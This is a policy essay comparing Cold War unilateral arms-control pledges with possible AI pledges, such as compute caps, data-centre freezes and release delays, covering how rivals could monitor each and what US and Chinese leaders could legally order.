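SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, shows that rivals can pledge to follow a negotiated treaty that never took effect. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It capped each side's number of long-range missiles and bombers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. Both governments still said they would keep to its main limits. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, promised in 1982 not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

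Satellites could count silos, bombers and missile submarines, and the negotiators had already worked out the counting rules. Each side could also watch the other remove old weapons to make room for new ones. When a new American missile submarine put to sea in 1985, the navy dismantled an older one to stay within the limits.

The two countries still quarrelled over details. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden type of missile and of encrypting too much of the data its test missiles sent back. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer consider itself bound by the limits. That November the United States exceeded one of them, a ceiling of 1,320, by fitting cruise missiles to one more B-52 bomber. Moscow said it would stay within the limits for the time being. The informal regime had lasted more than seven years, longer than the treaty's term, which would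 have ended in 1985.

### Pledges that cost very little

In January 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin declared that by 30 May their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. Crews gave the missiles no target or, if a missile required one, a point in the open ocean. Russian generals later said in a television interview that they could restore the old targets within minutes, and no outsider could check whether they had removed them. The pledge may have reduced the harm an accidental launch could do. It is nearly useless as a test of restraint, because a government would gain little by breaking it and nobody would notice if it did.

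A breach of the 2022 anti-satellite pledge, by contrast, would be obvious. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind and invited other countries to make the same commitment. Nearly 40 did, most of them American allies. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9.

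Russia and China voted against, and neither made the pledge. They objected that it did not restrict the weapons themselves. The objection was fair, since the United States had offered only to give up destructive tests of a capability it had already demonstrated in 2008. The large number of countries that joined can therefore obscure the absence of the two that mattered most.

### Two attempts to repeat 1991

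The cuts in the Treaty of Moscow began as an informal offer. At a summit in November 2001, George W. Bush told Putin that the United States was prepared to cut its deployed strategic warheads by about two thirds, citing his father's initiatives as the example. Sokov and Potter report that Putin agreed to match the cut but insisted on a treaty, which the two presidents signed six months later. It allowed each side 1,700 to 2,200 warheads but had no verification provisions of its own, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Many Russian experts came to regard even this treaty as an unnecessary concession.

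Barack Obama met a firmer refusal when he proposed that he and the Russian president jointly declare a limit of 1,000 deployed warheads, about a third below the New START ceiling. A declaration would have avoided a Senate vote, which Obama expected to lose. Sokov and Potter date the proposal to January 2013, but when Obama publicly proposed a one-third cut in Berlin that June, he spoke of negotiating it with Russia. Russia would not discuss lower numbers unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

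Both proposals were meant to solve American problems that Russia did not share. Bush wanted to avoid long negotiations, and Obama wanted to avoid needing Senate approval. The 1991 offer by Bush's father also addressed a Soviet fear of losing control over warheads in the republics. Sokov and Potter concluded in 2018 that a new initiative of this sort could succeed only if its first step responded to specific Russian concerns, or at least did not add to them. They expected the main resistance to come from Moscow, which distrusted informal arrangements.

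### Putin's offer to keep New START's limits

Seven years later Moscow made the informal offer and Washington asked for a treaty. New START, due to expire on 5 February 2026, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to those limits for another year if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang 2025) notes that he did not require an agreement or even an American announcement. But he said the arrangement would not survive American steps that upset the balance, such as preparations to put missile interceptors in space.

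Trump called Putin's proposal a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day New START expired, Trump wrote that it had been badly negotiated and that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The German broadcaster DW reported the post as a rejection. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement that week. Although Putin had proposed an informal extension, his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said afterwards that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Asked about a deal on 17 February, Yeaw answered, "I know of no such agreement" (Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*).

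The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had meanwhile told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. He thought Washington was in no hurry to exceed them. So for a time in early 2026, the two countries may have been restraining each other without any American promise, an arrangement close to pure tacit bargaining.

On 11 November 2026 the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Russia's alliance with several former Soviet states, expressed regret that Putin's initiative to keep the New START status quo had not been put into effect, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Eight days later Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks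 (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

The offer therefore failed as a shared commitment. It is also difficult to determine whether both sides have stayed within the limits. Satellites can still count launchers, but they can't see how many warheads each missile carries. American inspectors used to check this on Russian bases but have not been there since 2020. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect the caps. The American government later judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, a finding quoted in the Federation of American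 Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Putin's 2025 offer included no verification that could have resolved the doubt.

A breach could also grow quickly, because both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto missiles already in service. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could get ahead if Washington began a race to load them, Arms Control Today reported.

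### The cases side by side

| Pledge | What the first mover gave up | Did the rival match it? | Could a rival see cheating? | How long did it last? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | All tests | Yes, after a few days' delay | Mostly, but not small underground tests | Almost 3 years | Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | 4 months | A treaty replaced it |
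| Bomb material, 1964 | Surplus production | In words; in practice unclear | Partly for plutonium, hardly for uranium | US cuts lasted | No clear end |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The whole arsenal | Signed a treaty, then cheated | No | Still US policy | A treaty took it over |
| SALT II limits, from 1979 | Forces above the limits | Mostly | Mostly | Over 7 years | United States openly exceeded a limit |
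| Soviet test halt, 1985 | All tests | No | Mostly | Almost 19 months | Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Testing pauses since 1990 | All nuclear explosions | Yes, by 1996 | Yes, except very small tests | Over 30 years | Continuing, under strain |
| Detargeting, 1994 | Stored target data | It said so | No | Unknown | No announced end |
| Bush's offer, 2001 | About two thirds of deployed warheads | Yes, but wanted a treaty | Partly, through START inspections until 2009 | 6 months as an offer | A treaty replaced it |
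| Obama's offer, 2013 | Nothing yet | No | Does not apply | Never began | Russia refused |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Not Russia or China | Yes | No announced end by 2025 | No announced end by 2025 |
| New START limits, 2025 | Deployments above the limits | No formal reply | Launchers yes, warheads no | Unclear | No agreement by November 2026 |

### What the lasting pledges had in common

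How much each side still wanted the weapon or activity being restricted explains more of the outcomes in this table than any other factor. The Soviet Union halted nuclear testing in 1985 and again in 1991, and the weapons, countries and means of detection were much the same both times. In 1985 American laboratories had new warheads to develop, and the government refused to stop testing. By the autumn of 1992 the United States had no new warheads in development, and Congress could impose a pause over the president's objections. Relations between the two countries had also changed completely, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations. But American officials were still defending testing in October 1991, when relations were already good.

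How easily a pledge can be monitored is a weaker guide to whether a rival will match it than one might expect. Gorbachev's halt was fairly easy to monitor, and so is a ban on blowing up satellites, but the rival ignored the first and rejected the second. Being able to check a pledge does not persuade a rival that does not want to stop. Monitoring mattered more once both sides had joined. It let them keep to the SALT II limits for years in spite of bitter disputes, while the lack of it let the Soviet Union build a biological weapons programme in secret while party to a treaty that banned it.

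Legal status also doesn't reliably predict whether a commitment was kept. The Soviet Union violated the binding Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, but mostly respected the numerical limits of SALT II, which never entered into force. In the better cases, a negotiated text defined what was restricted. A treaty replaced Kennedy's pledge after only four months, and the testing pauses rely on the CTBT's definition and monitoring stations even though that treaty has not entered into force.

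In the known cases, governments mostly ended their pledges publicly. The Soviet Union announced both of its returns to testing, and Reagan announced the end of the SALT II limits six months before the United States exceeded one. The detection lag therefore seems less important than it did in the calculations with Axelrod's payoffs, and readiness to resume seems more important. In 1961 the United States learned of the Soviet decision at once but was far behind in preparing to test in the atmosphere. A government that stops work may also lose the staff and facilities it would need to resume.

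### Why these cases can mislead

A weakness of that last finding is that the table would list a pledge as a success if a government broke it in secret and nobody found out. The Soviet biological programme nearly stayed hidden until after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the detargeting pledge could have been broken in its first week without anyone knowing.

The cases are also famous ones, which makes them a poor sample. Leaders announced them in major speeches, or something dramatic followed. An offer that a rival ignored is likely to survive only in a diplomatic archive. Suppose, as an invented example, that rivals had made 40 such pledges and matched 10. If historians remembered nine of the matched pledges but only six of the 30 unmatched ones, nine of the 15 known cases, or 60 percent, would be successes, although the true rate was 25 percent. The bias could also run the other way, because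 a government that quietly declines to build a weapon, and whose rival quietly does the same, may leave no speech to study.

The twelve cases also provide much less information than twelve independent trials would. The United States took part in all of them, and Moscow was a main rival in each. Four concern nuclear testing, and the earlier ones influenced the later ones. For example, Kennedy limited his pledge to atmospheric tests partly because of what had happened in 1961.

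The hardest problem to correct for is that governments choose what to pledge. They tend to offer what they can spare, when they expect a good reception, and both habits make success more likely. Kennedy, Nixon and, in 1991, Bush all did this. Their record is a reasonable guide to what happens when a state gives up something it no longer much wants. Far fewer states have given up something they still badly wanted, and the clearest example is probably the Soviet halt of 1985, which the United States never matched.

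## What could an AI pledge cover, and could a rival see it being kept?

A government or company that wanted to do for AI what Bush did for tactical nuclear weapons would first have to decide what to give up. It could stop training models above a set level of compute, limit the use of AI to automate AI research, or withhold new models from the public. It could also stop building data centres above a set size, keep AI out of certain military decisions, or let its rival take part in safety tests before each release. These pledges differ greatly in how much the pledger would sacrifice, and even more in what a rival could observe without sending inspectors.

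### What a rival can see

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, and a private research group can monitor them with satellite images that anyone can buy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for cooling units around a building or on its roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The researchers use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Building and air-quality permits supply some of the missing information. The estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

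In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with about 946 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and about 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

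Chinese sites are visible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began. The first building was running by June 2025, which the researchers inferred partly from the coloured blurs that spinning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above its cooling towers. A crane still stood over the next building, so they judged that one unfinished. By August the site had about 170 MW of capacity and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. A rival watching from the start would have had about 20 months' warning before the first building opened.

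*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that satellites can also detect the large amounts of heat that big sites give off and the large transmission lines they normally need. Private power plants are harder to rule out. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply.

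Chip sales provide another way to count chips, because very few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1,300 MW, more than New Carlisle can draw, so anyone hiding that many would have to spread them across several sites. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and sales records from Western firms leave out the Huawei chips at Horinger.

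People who work on a secret project may talk. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, and suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards would probably work better on company staff than on people inside a secret state project.

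Published models are also evidence. A rival can test a new model on the day it comes out, and can examine the model itself if the developer releases its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and use spies. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants American agencies to improve their monitoring of foreign computing power, partly because governments may need a deal before the technology for more intrusive checks is ready. IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology.

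### What outside monitoring misses

Public tracking is far from complete. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Intelligence agencies may do much better, but small sites are hard for anyone to track.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of that size needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container. In a test they cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who tried hard could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000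 H100-equivalents.

How much a hidden site matters depends on how much training it can do. Researchers count training compute in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that an H100 in training runs at 40 percent of its peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. The time for a run is then

FLOP / (number of chips × 0.4 × 1.979 × 10^15) seconds.

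The table applies this to four cluster sizes. The Colossus 2 figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 months | 4 years | 40 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | Usually, unless someone hides it |
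| 81,000 (Horinger) | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months | Yes |
| 1.16 million (Colossus 2) | 3 hours | 30 hours | 13 days | Yes |

Published proposals would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed the lowest limit in about two weeks but would need decades to exceed the highest. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce against hidden sites, though it also permits more powerful models.

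The last row shows a bigger problem. The location of Colossus 2 is publicly known, yet the data centre could exceed even the highest limit in under two weeks while looking much as it does when it answers customers' questions. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company is using a data centre, let alone what the company is using it for.

A rival could use an electricity meter to check whether a data centre is training an AI model. In each step of a training run, the chips calculate heavily and then use less power while they exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a site's main supply that took at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found was to vary the work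 in each step, which hid up to 73 percent of five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise raised the compute needed by 93 to 267 percent.

These results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger a false detection. The meter also has to be outside the operator's control. A rival can't read the meter from orbit, so the pledging side would have to let someone install it.

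Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google method for doing this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions, over ordinary internet links, matched one trained in a single place. That model is small by frontier standards, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade if such methods keep improving.

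A government could still find scattered chips on its own soil. Parshall calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s, with its cooling, uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes. A developer would need about 131 such clusters, each hidden behind the meter of a much larger customer, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. The United States has about 235,000 suitable hosts, so a random visit would have a 0.056 percent chance of finding a cluster. About 5,300 visits over the two years would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and American workplace safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year. A utility in British Columbia cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent by comparing readings from different points on the grid. Much of that theft was by cannabis growers, whose sites drew about as much power as 16 H100s.

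All of this relies on honestly reported meter data and the right to enter buildings, so it would help the US government check American companies but do little to help it check the Chinese government.

Finally, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms make any fixed cap out of date. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms now become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that kept to a cap of 10^26 FLOP could, in just over two years, train a model that would take 10^27 FLOP today. If governments also restricted research and the gain fell to 1.5 times a year, this would take almost six years.

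### Capping training compute

A developer that capped the size of its training runs would keep its existing models but give up the next generation. If the cap were well above its current runs, the developer would lose little at first, and more as its planned runs exceeded the cap.

The rival could see the data centres but not the training run inside them. It would probably learn of a breach from a leak, an intelligence source or the release of an unexpectedly capable model, though better algorithms might also explain such a model. Detection would realistically take three months to a year, and the rival might never find out about a model that the company kept for internal use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets the standard of catching a violator before it gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage", and detection this slow would usually fail to meet it.

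The rival would also have little time to detect a training run in progress. Parshall calculates that, at today's rates of improvement, no run is worth continuing for more than about four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it.

A developer that paused training could restart it within days or weeks, because its chips would still be running, probably serving customers.

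*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests responding to ambiguous evidence by first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. Without a treaty, the accused side has no duty to give even that initial explanation.

### Limiting automated research

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all their AI research by 2028, according to IFP. A company that pledged to limit automated research would give up what it expects to be its main source of speed. Such a pledge might be the most valuable of the six because it addresses the worry that models could improve faster than people can check them. IFP also observes that "pacing", a popular word for the idea, is vague. A rival could hardly check whether a company was keeping such a pledge unless its limits were defined.

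Even a precise pledge would be hard for a rival to monitor. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind them had taken less than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more, but from outside it looks like any other use of a data centre. Automation also leaves fewer people who might report a breach.

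The pace of progress is also a poor guide to whether a pledge is being kept. In August 2026, Anthropic's tests showed its newest models on a steeper trend, while independent tests showed no recent speed-up. A rival might need a year or more to become confident that the other side had broken its pledge, but the company that made the pledge could return to full automation in hours by restoring its agents' permissions.

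### Holding back releases and sharing tests

A developer that delays a release loses sales and users. Rivals can easily spot a broken pledge if the model goes on public sale, because everyone can see it within hours. They would take longer to notice a quiet release to selected customers, perhaps several months. Ending the delay means turning on access to a finished model, which takes days at most. A developer can later withdraw that access, but if it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

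Delaying a model's release mainly gives others time to prepare. If a new model is good at finding security flaws, a few months' delay lets software companies fix many of them first. But the developer can still use the model internally or train a better one, and the delay helps less if a rival is about to release something similar. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months. It calculated in 2026 that the United States had about four months left to prepare for Chinese models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at cyberattacks.

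Shared testing before release takes some time and means giving up some secrecy. The rival takes part in the tests or receives the results, so the pledging side supplies the evidence that it is keeping its pledge. A public release that skipped the tests would be obvious within days. However, the rival couldn't be sure that the developer had tested the same model it later released, or that it had no stronger model in private use. Outside evaluators placed inside the company could reduce that uncertainty.

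Some chips have a security feature, Confidential Computing, that is meant to let two parties run a test without seeing each other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attacker, which matters a great deal if the two parties are the United States and China. Either country could also end the arrangement by not taking part in the next test.

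### A freeze on large data centres

A promise to build no new data centres above, say, 100 MW would be the easiest to check. That is ten times the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable, so a builder would find it hard to exceed the limit by accident or in secret. An intelligence agency that looked regularly would probably notice a breach within a few weeks to three months. A private group might take longer; the published record for Horinger, for example, has no entries between June 2025 and March 2026.

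Restarting is slow because even the fastest builders need most of two years to turn empty land into a working site. So the rival would learn of a breach more than a year before the new computers were running, which is enough time to resume its own building. None of the other five pledges gives as much warning.

A freeze would also hold back useful services along with dangerous research, because the same data centres train models and serve hospitals, businesses and other users. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the pledging side would give up that growth.

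Meanwhile, the existing sites would keep running, and their owners could replace old chips with new ones. The work new chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so after two years a site with the same power supply could have about 2.6 times the computing power. A builder could also put up many sites just under the limit, although large chip orders would probably reveal this.

Beijing would also object to a freeze at today's sizes, because it would preserve the United States' large lead in big data centres. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) points out that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China might find a common ceiling more acceptable if it could build up to it, but then the world's total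 computing power would keep growing.

### Keeping AI out of military decisions

A government could promise, for example, that no AI system would decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It would give up some speed in a crisis, but very little if its commanders wanted a human to decide anyway.

A rival could read the published doctrine, study contracts and watch exercises, but none of these would show what software was running in a command post. The rival might take years to discover a breach, or discover it only during a war. If the software already existed, the state that made the pledge might be able to start using it again by changing a setting.

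In this respect the pledge resembles the 1994 promise by the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other. It could still be worth making, because a government that fears an accidental war gains from keeping its own machines out of the decision, whatever its rival does.

### The six pledges compared

The lags in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Pledge | What the pledging side loses | Evidence without inspections | Likely detection lag | What restarting requires |
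|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above a set level of compute | The next generation of models | Leaks, intelligence, new releases | 3 to 12 months, or never for a secret model | Days or weeks, to move chips back to training |
| Limits on automated AI research | Faster research | Leaks, intelligence, pace of progress | A year or more | Hours, to restore the agents' permissions |
| Delayed or restricted release | Sales and users | The product itself | Hours if public, months if private | Days at most, to turn on access |
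| No new data centres above a set size | Growth in computing for every purpose | Satellite images, permits, power lines, chip orders | Weeks to 3 months | Most of two years, to build |
| No AI in named military decisions | Some speed in a crisis | Doctrine, contracts, exercises, spies | Years | Hours if the software exists |
| Shared safety tests before release | Time and some secrecy | The tests, and any release that skips them | Days if public, unknown for private models | Nothing |

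### Warheads, weights and chips

In 1991 the two armies promised to destroy physical objects. Once an army had taken a nuclear shell apart, it had one fewer and needed a factory to make another. However, its rival couldn't count the shells accurately.

Outsiders may know more about AI hardware than American intelligence knew about Soviet nuclear shells, since they can trace more than three quarters of the chips to an owner. But for AI, use matters at least as much as possession, because a chip that screens medical scans can train a forbidden model later the same day. Possession mattered most in 1991, when the weapons in question were shells with only one purpose.

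Model weights are harder still to give up convincingly, because a company that deleted the files in front of witnesses might have another copy elsewhere. A pledge to destroy a model is therefore much less convincing than a pledge to destroy a warhead.

Idle chips are more like the naval warheads that Bush brought ashore, because their owner can put them back to use. A rival might see that a whole data centre had gone idle, since its cooling towers would stop producing vapour and the building would cool down. This would be better evidence than outsiders had about what was inside Soviet bunkers. Idle chips also lose their advantage as newer ones overtake them, but that takes years, and switching them back on might take only days.

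Destroying the chips would be the closest equivalent to what the armies did. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $26 billion per gigawatt of capacity, so the hardware at New Carlisle would be worth about $27 billion. Destroying it would be a costlier signal than any Bush attempted, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will do it.

Nuclear history also suggests that outside monitoring is most likely to fail at undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier system concentrated on the plants that governments had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Similarly, an AI rival with excellent pictures of every known data centre could miss a secret one.

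### Which pledges combine value with visible compliance?

The freeze on large data centres comes closest, because it limits something that matters and the rival would know of a breach long before suffering from it. But it would take effect slowly and would not limit the models that existing sites could train next month. Delayed release is nearly as visible and requires giving up much less, so it is a sensible first step, particularly for models with dangerous cyber or biological skills. Shared testing is also worth including, provided nobody mistakes it for a limit on development.

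The compute cap and the limits on automated research address the danger more directly, but a rival would have to take both largely on trust. The compute cap would be easier to check, because the pledging side could let its rival meter the power supply of named data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though one such scheme would require installing special hardware inside them.

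A cap with meters would also work better alongside a freeze, which would limit the number of large sites that needed meters. The meters would show whether those sites were training. Neither measure would find a hidden cluster of 50,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

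## Who can make such a pledge when private companies build the AI?

Bush announced his cuts on a Friday evening, and American bombers came off alert the next day. He could do this because the government owned the aircraft and bombs and employed the crews, and the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Private companies own most American frontier AI, and their engineers don't take orders from the president.

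On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed the steel. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did the same on 2 June, by six votes to three. The Court held that commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to run private industry at home. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, doubtful when Congress is silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. No statute clearly authorises a president to stop companies from training AI models.

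### What a president could order now

A president fully controls only the government's own work. He or she could order the armed forces and the national laboratories not to train large models, but they build few of the most advanced ones. The AI pledge most like those of 1991 is therefore a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because a president could carry out that promise through the military chain of command.

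The government is also a customer. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 that lets agencies end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. A president could use such power to reward restraint, but so far the government has used its buying power against restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court.

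Courts also limit what the government can demand of its contractors. In 2021 several judges blocked President Biden's order requiring contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19. And a developer that earns most of its money from private customers could give up its government contracts to avoid such demands.

The Commerce Department can apply export controls quickly, because it can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter. But a developer that trains a model in Texas and keeps the weights there has not exported anything. The controls could still disrupt its work, since showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export.

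Emergency powers reach further but are legally shakier. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in an emergency if the threat comes wholly or largely from abroad and a foreign party has an interest in the property involved. Government lawyers might point to the Gulf investment funds that own shares in several American developers. Judges would probably want more than that before letting a president halt a domestic industry. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act did not let Trump impose tariffs.

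The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to fill government orders first and allocate scarce materials. In 2023 Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Using the Act to block the supply of chips for such runs would go much further, and no court has ruled on whether a president could do that.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 attempts nothing like that. The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The decision is based on a classified measure of hacking ability rather than on training compute, R&D World (2026) reports. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier plan) before they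 release a model to other trusted partners. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order's statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 has no more legal force. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories left open the possibility of making the accord law later.

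### What needs Congress

Congress could require every American developer to stop. One narrower proposal, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would control release more than training. It would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legal "speed limits" on using AI to build its own successors, along with compulsory risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a waiting period of 14 days. Amodei does not want Congress to impose a pause, which he calls "both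 infeasible and undesirable".

Support for binding rules goes beyond the companies. In August 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" and endorsed a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The letter asks the government to back international work on tools for managing the pace of automated AI research, which is a much weaker measure than a law requiring anyone to stop.

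Companies could challenge a statute too, perhaps by arguing that publishing a model is speech. But a statute would be much more likely to survive in court than an order based on stretched emergency powers.

### Promising things to other governments

The promise itself faces fewer legal obstacles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or new legislation for any action that would "obligate" the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Bush's 1991 pledges were only political commitments, so the act did not prevent them. It would be even less of a barrier to a pledge on commercial AI, since a chatbot is not obviously an armament. The act could matter if a president made a binding promise to limit military AI.

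Since 2023, the State Department has also had to send Congress each month the texts of non-binding international instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, and to publish them later. The rule exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It would probably cover a joint text on AI negotiated by American and Chinese officials, but probably not a speech made without negotiation, even if Beijing responded with a speech of its own.

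So a president can promise Beijing a halt more easily than deliver one.

### What Beijing could order

China's leaders have more ways to make companies comply, and companies there have fewer ways to resist. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so the same officials can act through the state or the Party. Under rules in force since August 2023, many generative AI services must pass a security assessment and be registered before companies offer them to the public. Those rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so Beijing's published rules, like most American proposals, control release better than training.

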